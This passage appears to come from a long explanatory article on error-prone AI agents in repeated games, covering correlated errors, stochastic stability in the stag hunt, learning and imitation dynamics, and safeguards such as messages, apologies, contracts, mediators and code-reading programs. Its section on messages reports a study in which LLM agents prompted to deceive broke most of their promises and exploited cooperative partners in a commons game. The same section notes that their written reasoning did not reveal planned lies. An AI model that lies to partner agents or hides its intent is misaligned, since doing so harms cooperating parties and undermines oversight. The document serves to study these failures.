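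$$P(\text{both err}) = \epsilon^2 + \rho\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon).$$

At ε = 1% and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.505%, about 50 times the 0.01% for independent errors. This value of ρ is a little below the earlier estimate of 0.7 from hard tasks.

Each agent still errs as often as before, so more joint errors mean fewer separate ones. The probability that exactly one agent errs is $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)$, which falls from 1.98% to 0.99%. That usually helps a pair, because most disputes start when one agent defects and the other doesn't. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents that err together return to cooperation in the next round, and their cooperation rate rises from 97% to about 98%. Contrite agents also recover at once, since both have lost their good standing and neither may retaliate. Generous tit-for-tat gains nothing on average, because each agent responds to the other's defection regardless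 of its own last move. Two ordinary tit-for-tat agents that err together go straight into mutual defection, which is worse than taking turns to defect.

For larger groups, the correlation between pairs isn't enough, and we have to say how errors cluster. In a simple model, with probability ρ the whole group faces the same input in a round, and either everyone errs (with probability ε) or nobody does. Otherwise the agents err independently. Any two agents then have a correlation of exactly ρ, and the probability of a round without errors is

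$$\rho(1-\epsilon) + (1-\rho)(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With 100 agents, ε = 1% and ρ = 0.5, a group that tolerates no defections cooperates for 3.1 rounds on average, compared with 1.6 when errors are independent. In the stag hunt, an agent that joins gets 5 if all the others join and 0 otherwise, while an agent that plays safe gets 4. These payoffs also apply when an agent joins or plays safe by mistake. Trying to join gives a higher expected payoff than trying to play safe in groups of up to 53 agents, compared with 23 when errors are independent. Once ρ is above about 0.79, this is true for groups of any size, because an agent that joins successfully can be fairly sure that the others have too.

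Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on large groups loosens in a similar way. If errors are shared within separate clusters of $K$ agents, the bound allows up to $K$ times as much information, and if the whole group shares its errors, the bound no longer depends on group size.

Correlation is harmful when a group relies on errors being spread out. The 100 agents that tolerate four defections per round cooperate for an average of 291 rounds if their errors are independent, but only 149 if ρ = 0.5. Tolerating five or even fifty defections can't raise the average above 200 rounds, because all 100 agents defect together in one round out of 200. Similarly, a little spare capacity is enough for the server if errors are independent, because more than ten agents almost never overuse it by mistake in the same round. Shared errors cause the same amount of overuse on average, but in some rounds every agent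 exceeds its share.

Correlated errors harm backups most. If three agents each keep a copy of a file and lose it independently in 1% of rounds, all three copies disappear together once in a million rounds. With ρ = 0.5, that happens about once in 200 rounds. A fourth or tenth copy held by the same model would hardly change the figure, since the shared fault destroys them all.

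## Where a population ends up when errors never stop

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, and both are trembling-hand perfect, so an owner can't use that criterion to predict which one a population of agents will be in a year from now. Agents adapt to what the others have been doing, and occasionally enough of them err together to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. Over a long period, the population should spend most of its time in the equilibrium that takes more errors to leave.

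*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) turned this idea into a method. In both models, agents usually switch to the action that has been doing best but occasionally make a mistake. In Young's model, each agent knows only part of the history of play. As long as every mistake remains possible, the share of time the population spends in each outcome settles to a long-run value that doesn't depend on where it started. An outcome is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the error rate does.

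This differs from evolutionary stability, which tests a single small invasion of a very large population. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which applies stochastic stability to populations of AI agents, points out that a population can resist any single invasion of this kind and still be displaced by a rare sequence of them.

### Ten agents in a stag hunt

Suppose ten agents play the stag hunt, and each round every agent chooses one action to play against all nine others. Each intends to play whatever would have done best against the others' last actions. Joining beats playing safe only if more than 4/5 of the others join, so an agent intends to join if at least eight of the other nine joined last round.

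When all ten agents are joining, two errors in the same round are enough to end joint effort. If one agent errs, each of the other nine still saw eight others join, so all ten intend to join in the next round. If two agents err, each of the other eight saw only seven others join and switches to playing safe. The two that erred each saw eight others join, so they intend to join, but they are now alone and give up a round later.

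Getting back takes nine. If eight agents join by mistake, each of them saw only seven others join and returns to playing safe.

At ε = 1%, the probability of two or more errors in a round is

$$1-0.99^{10}-10\times0.01\times0.99^{9}\approx 0.0043,$$

or about once in 230 rounds. The probability of nine or more is about $10^{-17}$. At one round per second, the agents would lose joint effort in about four minutes and recover it after three billion years.

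| Error rate | Average rounds until joint effort ends | Average rounds until it returns |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 22,000 | $10^{26}$ |
| **1%** | 230 | $10^{17}$ |
| **5%** | 12 | 54 billion |
| **10%** | 3.8 | 110 million |

More reliable agents sustain joint effort for longer but take far longer to recover it, so they spend a smaller share of time on it in the long run. When errors are rare, the ratio of time in joint effort to time in safe play is about $10\epsilon^9/45\epsilon^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^7$. Playing safe is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) likewise compares how hard each equilibrium is to escape, but for risk-sensitive agents.

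An error rate of 1% is far below the 20% limit calculated earlier for the stag hunt, but that limit applied to an agent whose partner always intends to join. Here the agents react to a single round, so two errors in that round can change every agent's intentions.

### Risk dominance

Game theorists call joint effort payoff-dominant because it gives both agents more. Playing safe is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, playing safe yields 4, while joining yields 2.5 on average. In a symmetric two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one where an agent loses more by switching alone (4 here, compared with 1 under joint effort). Except for rounding in small groups, it also takes more errors to leave.

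With the other payoffs unchanged, joint effort would be risk-dominant if the safe option's payoff were below 2.5. An owner choosing between protocols should therefore consider an agent's payoff when its partner fails to cooperate, as well as its payoff when both cooperate.

The prediction doesn't require every agent to follow the same rule. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) considers populations in which some agents reply to past play, others copy successful agents and others mix the two. An outcome is stochastically stable for any mixture of these rules if each rule separately favours it, meaning that agents are no more likely to switch away from it than to switch towards it from the mirror-image situation. This holds whether the agents revise together or at different times. The result is useful in a multipolar deployment, where nobody knows every agent's rule. Newton also cites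 a 2010 proof by Peski that the risk-dominant outcome is stochastically stable on any network when agents reply to past play with uniform errors.

### When agents err more in one outcome than in the other

So far, we have assumed that agents err equally often in both outcomes. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that this assumption determines where the population ends up. If errors represent experiments, for example, agents that already get the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment, while agents stuck in a worse equilibrium have more.

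Suppose the ten agents err at rate $\epsilon$ around safe play but only at rate $\epsilon^a$ around joint effort. The probability of leaving joint effort is then roughly $45\epsilon^{2a}$ per round, and the probability of returning is still about $10\epsilon^9$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the population spends almost all its time in joint effort if $2a > 9$, which means $a > 4.5$.

If agents revise one at a time, eight errors can be enough to restore joint effort, because one of the two agents still playing safe may revise first and join. The threshold is then exactly 4. It also approaches 4 in large groups, where about 20% of agents must err to end joint effort and about 80% to restore it. So the population ends up cooperating if the error rate of cooperating agents is below roughly the fourth power of the rate for agents playing safe.

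When agents err in 10% of rounds while playing safe, the group of ten spends most of its time in joint effort only if each cooperating agent errs less often than about once in 70,000 decisions.

Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. However errors affect play, some choice of error rates makes the population's long-run behaviour approach any given pattern that could persist without errors, including any strict equilibrium, as those rates shrink to zero. Without restrictions on how error rates vary, adding errors therefore rules out none of these patterns.

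The result holds only if the error rates approach zero at different speeds. If cooperating agents always err a hundredth as often as the others, playing safe still wins as both rates approach zero. But a fixed ratio can matter a great deal at actual error rates. Lowering the error rate during joint effort from 1% to 0.01% increases the average time before joint effort ends from 230 rounds to about 2.2 million.

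van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, replied with a model of why errors vary. Their agents can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, which is costly, so they take more care when a mistake would lose more. In the stag hunt, a mistake loses 1 in joint effort and 4 in safe play. Agents are therefore more careful in safe play, which makes the harder equilibrium to leave even harder to leave. With one of the cost functions in their paper, errors in joint effort become four times as common as errors in safe play as errors get rarer. This is a fixed ratio, so the original prediction stands. They show that it holds more generally under mild conditions on the cost of care.

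The logit rule favours safe play more strongly. With precision λ, the error rate is about $e^{-\lambda}$ in joint effort and $e^{-4\lambda}$, its fourth power, in safe play. For cooperation to last, errors would have to be rarer in joint effort.

Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from agents attending to the losses that mistakes would cause, and has little to do with the effort of avoiding them. The real disagreement seems to be whether agents experiment less when they are earning more, which favours joint effort, or take more care when they have more to lose, which favours safe play.

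Equal rates look like the best starting assumption for slips by AI agents, because errors in the payoff-scaling experiments did not depend steeply on the stakes. Deliberate changes may be different. Newton cites studies of coordination games in which people departed from the best reply partly on purpose, and an owner whose agent gets 4 when 5 is possible has a reason to try something else. Even so, nearly all the owners would have to try it at the same time.

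### How long the prediction takes to arrive

Stochastic stability describes where a population ends up, however long that takes. *Interactive Alignment* suggests it may be a better model of the medium run than a test against single invasions. This depends heavily on the number of agents and on which agents interact with each other.

If every agent deals with all the others, joint effort ends when at least a fifth of the agents err in the same round.

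| Number of agents | Errors needed to end joint effort | Average wait at ε = 1% | Average wait at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 2 | 230 rounds | 12 rounds |
| **20** | 4 | 23,000 rounds | 63 rounds |
| **50** | 10 | 14 billion rounds | 6,300 rounds |
| **100** | 20 | $4\times10^{19}$ rounds | 9.5 million rounds |

Larger groups sustain cooperation for longer here, because it breaks down only when a given share of the agents err together. Under grim trigger, larger groups lost cooperation sooner, because a single defection was enough to end it. If a hundred agents with a 1% error rate begin by joining, they will go on joining for longer than any period of practical interest, even though playing safe is the only stochastically stable outcome. If they begin by playing safe, they will likewise keep playing safe.

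Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, also concluded that history largely determines what large populations play when everyone can meet everyone else. For an owner, the first few rounds after a new protocol launches may therefore matter more than anything in the long-run theory.

Memory also lengthens the wait before errors end joint effort. If the ten agents reply to the average of the last five rounds, each bases its decision on 45 actions by the others and stops joining only if at least ten of these were safe. At ε = 1%, the probability that independent errors produce that many in a given five-round window is about 2 in 100 billion. Memory seems to protect joint effort with little downside, because although it would also slow the return from safe play, ten agents that reply to the last round almost never return anyway.

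Local interaction has the opposite effect. In a ring of 100 agents where each deals only with the two nearest agents on either side, an agent plays safe if even one of its four neighbours did so last round, since three joiners out of four is only 75%. One error makes four agents play safe in the next round, and safe play then spreads by two agents in each direction per round. At ε = 1%, about one new error occurs on the ring each round, and each starts its own spread. About half the agents play safe after five rounds, and almost no joint effort remains after about 15, compared with a wait of $4\times10^{19}$ rounds when everybody dealt with everybody.

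A larger ring doesn't delay the spread of the risk-dominant action, because errors start in more places. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives Ellison's theorem that, with a fixed number of neighbours and a sufficiently small error rate, the expected time for most agents to adopt that action stays constant as the population grows.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extended the comparison to other networks. They found that agents converge quickly when they have few connections, mostly to others nearby, and slowly on highly connected networks with long-range links. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that convergence time on random networks can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Agents on one shared server resemble the fully connected group. A supply chain, in which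 each firm's agent deals only with its immediate suppliers and customers, is closer to the ring, so safe play could spread along it quickly.

Correlated errors shorten the wait even in a fully connected group. In the earlier model of shared errors, with ρ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, all members err together once every 200 rounds on average, whether the group has ten members or a thousand. If a group of ten had been joining, all ten play safe by mistake. Each then sees nine partners playing safe and keeps playing safe.

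A shared error can also restore joint effort. If all ten agents join by mistake, each sees the other nine joining and carries on. With these rates, the group of ten spends about 41% of its time in joint effort in the long run, compared with almost none when errors are independent. A group of 100 spends about half. Joint effort and its absence are then both stochastically stable. But this assumes that shared errors are as likely to start joint effort as to end it. If the specification for a new protocol becomes unreadable, every copy of a model may fall back on the old interface, and it's hard to think of a fault that would make them all adopt the new one. Shared errors that could only end joint effort would make it end sooner and wouldn't help restore it.

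### Agents that learn by trial and error

The same selection occurs when two agents learn while still exploring at random. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action using the logit rule, given its partner's current action. In the long run, a pair playing the stag hunt spends time in joint effort, safe play and the two mismatched outcomes in the proportions

$$e^{\lambda} : e^{4\lambda} : 1 : 1.$$

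The exponents are the losses from switching alone, multiplied by the precision λ. At λ = 0.5, the pair spends 15% of its time in joint effort and 67% in safe play. At λ = 2, joint effort falls to 0.25% and safe play rises to 99.7%. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in a milder stag hunt, where joint effort pays 4, the safe option pays 3 and failed joint effort pays 1. In that game, at λ = 2, the pair spends 11.5% of its time in joint effort and 85.3% in safe play.

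Garrido-Merchán concludes that more training data, a larger network or a better learning rate won't close the gap, because the agents are correctly learning which action is safer with an unreliable partner. A deliberate bias in the learning rule can help. For instance, an agent with optimistic initial estimates keeps trying to join after early failures. Another remedy is leniency, where an agent partly ignores low payoffs that its partner's exploration may have caused.

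The wait is also short with only two agents. In the stag hunt used here, even at λ = 10, a pair leaves joint effort after about 44,000 revisions on average, which is few enough to happen during a long training run.

### Agents that copy success

Owners may not work out a best reply. They may instead copy whatever seems to be working for somebody else, and then where the population ends up depends partly on how they copy.

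Suppose the agents are paired at random each round, and afterwards everyone adopts the action with the higher average payoff in that round. If everyone is playing safe and two agents choose joint effort by mistake, they may be paired with each other. Both then get 5 while the rest get 4, so all the others copy them. Two errors can therefore restore joint effort in a group of any size if the two agents are paired, while the number of errors needed to end it grows with the group.

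With ten agents and ε = 1%, two errors can also end joint effort, and the group spends about 11% of its time in joint effort. With 20 agents, ending joint effort takes four errors, and the share rises to about 97%. Van Damme and Weibull note that Robson and Vega-Redondo reached this kind of result in 1996, with the payoff-dominant outcome prevailing in the long run even when it isn't risk-dominant.

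A lucky pairing lasts only one round, though, so the result depends on many agents copying it immediately. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* shows that the risk-dominant outcome can return in a model of this kind. At any fixed error rate, however low, a large enough population plays it nearly all the time.

Researchers more often assume that copying is gradual and based on average payoffs against the whole population. An agent picks another at random as a role model and switches to its strategy with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta(\pi_F-\pi_R)})$, where $\pi_F$ is the agent's own payoff, $\pi_R$ is the role model's and β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. Occasionally, an agent mutates, adopting a new strategy at random. The mutation rate $u$ is separate from the error rate ε.

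If mutations are very rare, each newcomer's strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then moves between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and only the takeover probabilities matter. In a population of $N$, a single newcomer takes over with probability

$$\left[1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\ \prod_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\beta\,d_j}\right]^{-1},$$

where $d_j$ is the newcomers' payoff advantage when there are $j$ of them. For ten agents in the stag hunt with β = 1, a single agent that plays safe takes over a population of joiners with probability 20%. A single joiner takes over a population that plays safe with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. When agents copy in this way, risk dominance wins again.

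The method is popular because it is fast, and Garrido-Merchán describes α-rank, which ranks trained AI policies, as an application of it. But its answer can be badly wrong when mutations are common. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated populations playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the partner a benefit. When mutations were vanishingly rare, agents cooperated little unless the benefit was more than twice the cost. In a population of 100 agents that respond only to their partner's last action, mutation rates of 1% to 3% produced the most cooperation, and cooperation could be high even when the benefit was only slightly above the cost.

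A version with three strategies helps explain this. Agents can always defect, always cooperate or play generous tit-for-tat. When mutations are rare, generous agents take over from defectors now and then, but the drift towards unconditional cooperation described earlier lets the defectors back in. Frequent mutations interrupt this cycle. They keep supplying generous agents, which sometimes become numerous enough to displace the defectors. They also keep a few defectors around, so unconditional cooperators do worse than generous agents and can't spread by drift.

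With 100 agents and a cost of 0.7 times the benefit, about 90% of actions were cooperative when the mutation rate $u$ was between 2.5% and 6.3%. Below 0.4%, almost everyone defected. Tkadlec and colleagues add that experiments suggest people's mutation rates are far too high for the rare-mutation method to be accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how often the owners of AI agents switch to an untried strategy, though in this model that rate determines whether the population cooperates.

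## Adding communication, contracts and other safeguards

Two agents spend a share $2\epsilon rL/(1+2\epsilon rL)$ of their rounds in dispute, where $\epsilon$ is each agent's error rate, $r$ is the chance that an error leads to retaliation, and $L$ is the average length of a dispute. A safeguard can lower $\epsilon$, $r$ or $L$, or change the payoffs to give agents more reason to cooperate. Several of the safeguards below improve one of these but worsen another.

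The most direct way to lower ε is to have a second agent check each action before it takes effect. If both agents err independently in 1% of decisions, a wrong action gets through only once in 10,000 decisions. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, and the correlation between copies is 0.7 as estimated earlier, both err in about 0.7% of decisions, so the check catches only about 30% of the errors. A different model, or a fixed rule that blocks any request above the quota, would probably catch far more.

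### Messages between agents

Cheap talk is game theorists' term for messages that are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. It can't make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the players have promised. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves cheap talk out of its comparison of cooperation mechanisms for this reason. But in a repeated game where cooperation is already an equilibrium, an agent can use a message to tell its partner that its last defection was a mistake, which might lower $r$ or $L$.

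Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested this with copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Two agents played 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the software flipped each intended action with probability 10%. The prompt included a warning that unintended actions could happen and a 70% chance of another round after each round. At this error rate, grim trigger needs a continuation probability (δ) of at least 0.64, so the stated 70% is only slightly above the minimum for sustaining cooperation with that strategy.

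Each agent had one of three personas. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead the other agent for their own benefit. Every pairing played 15 games without communication and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round.

Messages raised a neutral agent's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27, don't overlap. If these probabilities held in every round, an agent would take about 11 rounds without messages, and 4.5 with them, to try cooperating again, so the main effect was on $L$. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its partner, both agents then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection. In a game with messages,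 both defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

With messages, two neutral agents averaged 2.33 per round, still well below the 2.89 that two agents would average at this error rate if they always meant to cooperate. Two that always meant to defect would average 1.29. Even benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages, compared with 28% without.

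Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. In the two-player game, deceptive agents scored lower than both honest types against every kind of partner. Against neutral partners, for example, they averaged 1.69, while benevolent agents averaged 2.34. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring types spread, allowing messages eliminated the deceptive agents.

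The result reversed in a game with four players. Each round, an agent could either harvest apples from a common supply or clean up waste for no reward. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed about two cleaners.

| Average payoff per round | Deceiver, silent | Each other agent, silent | Deceiver, with messages | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
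| **One deceptive agent, three benevolent** | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **One deceptive agent, three neutral** | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more than they had without messages, and the deceiver's lead over them grew to about three and a half times its former size. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can stop cooperating with a liar, but here it could only stop cleaning, which would hurt everyone. A shared server is more like the cleaning game unless the provider can cut off one user at a time, so an owner should probably want the provider to have that power before relying on messages.

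### Apologies and false excuses

Accepting "it was a mistake" can prevent a dispute, but an agent that defected deliberately can say the same thing. With the payoffs used here, very patient agents can forgive at most a third of defections without making an occasional deliberate one worthwhile. If false excuses are as convincing as true ones, the same limit applies to excuses, so the partner has to reject two in three, including true ones. Each slip then still leads to three defections on average, as with generous tit-for-tat.

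A verifiable record of intent loosens this limit. Suppose the software around each agent stores what the agent read and planned before it acts, and the agent can't alter this later. Let the record clear 90% of genuine slips and, wrongly, 5% of deliberate defections. The partner forgives whenever the record clears the agent, and forgives a share $g$ of the remaining defections. Deliberate defection doesn't pay if

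$$0.05+0.95\,g \le \frac{1}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \le 0.30.$$

The partner then forgives a genuine slip with probability $0.9+0.1\times0.30=0.93$, so retaliation follows 7% of slips instead of 67%. Each retaliation is deliberate and still leads to three defections on average, counting itself. Each slip therefore produces $1+0.07\times3\approx1.2$ defections instead of 3. The most important rate to monitor is wrongful clearing, because if it exceeds a third, a player gains by defecting deliberately even when the partner never forgives anything else.

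An agent's written reasoning may be a poor record of whether it meant to break a promise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared planned lies with promises broken because the agent's action was flipped. A classifier trained on the words of the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling them apart, while one trained on the model's internal activations separated them perfectly. But the comparison had only 25 flipped cases, and the activations came from when the model was stating its choice, so a plain log of the chosen action would presumably have worked as well. Such a log would not be enough to identify perception errors, because an agent that misread its quota did choose to send too many jobs.

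Excusing every genuine slip also gives an agent's owner little reason to fix its errors, because each slip gives the agent a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Compensation removes this gain if the agent transfers 2 to its partner after each slip. A transfer of 3 covers the partner's whole loss.

Compensation also makes lying unattractive. An agent that defects and apologises every round gets $5-k$, where $k$ is the payoff it gives up to apologise. If $k$ is above 2, this is less than the 3 it would get from cooperating. An honest agent facing grim trigger at δ = 0.9 would give up as much as 18 to save the relationship. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) says costly apologies can work because they are worth more to somebody returning to a long cooperation than to somebody planning to defect again. According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, apologies can also work if nobody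 can fake them, which the record is meant to ensure.

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) simulated populations of 100 agents that could agree to cooperate in every round and pay compensation for a breach. Without apologies, an accidental defection ended the agreement, and the most successful agents then defected for the remaining rounds. When agents could keep the agreement alive by apologising with a payment, cooperation rose considerably even at a 10% error rate, provided the payment was larger than the cost of cooperating. With smaller payments, agents that defected and apologised every time took over, and cooperation fell. With very large payments, agents again responded to a breach by defecting for the remaining rounds.

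Language models don't all follow this logic. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told two copies of a model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, let each apologise in up to 30 words, and then asked both for their next action. After exploiting their partners, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. The partners they had exploited still retaliated 34% and 54% of the time. Some Claude agents proposed to "cooperate" by choosing the option that was actually defection, so messages can cause perception errors as well as repair them.

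In a second experiment, an apologising agent could take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had just exploited its partner.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 | 21% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 | 3% |

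Claude agents did better without paying, with mutual cooperation in 9 of 16 trials. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures don't show what the payments caused, and the points had no effect on any later score. Nobody told the models that the defection had been an accident. Still, an owner who programs an agent to trust any apology that comes with a payment would have been wrong about two of the four models.

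### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
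| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it's better if the other agent delegates too. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, whatever δ is. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect because defecting is now weakly dominated. If there is any chance that the other agent will delegate by mistake, delegating is the better choice.

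A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose each agent that cooperates collects a payment $M$ from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. If only one defects, it gets $5-M$ and the cooperator gets $M$. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when $M$ is above 2, and better against a defector when $M$ is above 1. With $M=3$, cooperation is strictly dominant, so once the contract is in force, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

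Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both mechanisms, as well as repeated play and reputation. If a game has finitely many players and actions, and every player strictly prefers some outcome to one of the game's Nash equilibria, then each of the four mechanisms can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough δ, and reputation also needs full histories that include partners' past partners. The proofs all use a version of grim trigger, in which everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome but switches to the Nash equilibrium if anyone deviates.

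The theorem does not account for errors, which affect the four mechanisms very differently. In repeated play, the proof uses a permanent trigger, so one error ends cooperation. A mediator's actions depend only on who has delegated in the current round. If one of two agents fails to delegate and defects, each gets 1 instead of 3, but the next round is unaffected. At an error rate of ε = 1%, each agent averages about 2.96 per round.

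The same rule is much more fragile in a large group. If a mediator cooperates only when all 100 agents delegate, and each fails to delegate 1% of the time, the mediator defects for everybody in 63% of rounds. To avoid this, the mediator would need to tolerate a few missing agents, which weakens the incentive to delegate in the same way as the tolerance for defections discussed earlier.

Under the contract with $M=3$, an agent that slips gets 2 and its partner still gets 3. Cooperating remains the best choice for both in the next round, so there is no reason to retaliate. False records are the main danger. If the system records an action wrongly with probability μ, cooperation stays dominant only if

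$$M(1-2\mu) > 2.$$

With $M=3$, this holds when μ is below 1/6. Raising $M$ to 10 raises that limit to 40%, but one false record then moves 10 points from one agent to the other, more than three rounds of cooperation are worth. The agent that collects the penalty also gains from reporting a breach that never happened. Paying penalties to a third party would remove this motive, but every false penalty would then be a loss to the pair. If a wrongly penalised agent can leave the contract, the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma returns.

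### Which mechanisms language models use correctly

CoopEval tested the mechanisms on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played one another in four dilemmas and made more than 50,000 decisions. When the mechanism was a mediator or a contract, each agent proposed one and all agents voted on the proposals. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after simulated selection made models with higher payoffs more common.

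| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' own histories** | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Reputation, with longer chains of histories** | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier for an agent to understand. A contract makes the new incentives explicit, and a mediator leaves the agent to decide only whether to delegate, while reputation requires an agent to interpret other agents' histories. Giving agents more of this history made results worse. Tewolde also warns that CoopEval compares particular implementations of these mechanisms, and that agents in the reputation games had no agreed norm for judging one another.

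The weaker models account for much of the gap between mediation and contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable, which would look just like an error to its partners.

A failed delegation seems to have done more harm with three players than with two, as the calculation above predicts. Mediation achieved 83% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only 47% in the three-player public goods game, while contracts achieved 84% and 88%. Models also proposed worse mediators in the larger game, which may have contributed to the drop.

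Contracts were the least effective mechanism in the stag hunt, with an average payoff of 4.3, compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for the others. They were also the only mechanism that left GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B unable to coordinate reliably. Players in a stag hunt have no incentive to exploit a cooperator, so a contract may just give a weak model more to misunderstand. All six models are old, and the large gains from selection suggest that stronger models would do better. Tewolde lists tests against deceptive and exploitative opponents among those still to be done.

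### Agents that read one another's code

Owners could submit programs that read each other's code before acting, instead of choosing actions themselves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither owner would gain by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example uses a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate, and an owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects.

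Exact matching is brittle. In Filan's (2026) interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either program's code would make both programs defect. They would also defect if their owners wrote the same rule in different words, although neither owner would have made a mistake in any ordinary sense.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability $q$ it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Without the random chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, each level of simulation has a chance $q$ of being the last, so the chain ends after about $1/q$ levels on average, and every level above then copies the cooperation.

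The program works much like tit-for-tat, but it simulates its opponent instead of remembering past moves. If it cooperated outright too often, opponents could exploit it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows the probability of cooperating outright, $q$, to be as high as 2/3 in a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit falls to 1/3, the same as for forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, because both let some defections go unpunished.

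The 2022 note also shows that this program cooperates with some programs that work quite differently, including one that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will. Owners could therefore choose different methods independently and still end up cooperating, whereas a program that requires an exact match would defect against all of these other programs.

Execution errors matter little if they affect only the final action. The simulations still return cooperation, nobody responds to the slip, and each agent cooperates 99% of the time at ε = 1%. But if every simulated level can also go wrong, the cooperation rate $c$ satisfies

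$$c=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\big(q+(1-q)c\big).$$

At ε = 1%, this gives 97% for $q=1/3$, 86% for $q=5\%$ and 66% for $q=1\%$. A smaller $q$ makes the chain longer, and a single error in the chain can turn cooperation into defection. Language models would surely simulate one another imperfectly, so $q$ should be closer to the upper limit than "a small probability" suggests.

Other limits are practical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that the original design has difficulties with more than two players, and that giving all programs the same random numbers solves them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game, including mutual defection, survives because owners can always submit programs that ignore their input.

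*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Owners would still have to reveal their agents' full instructions, which many firms would refuse to do.

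### Delays, reversible actions and caps on retaliation

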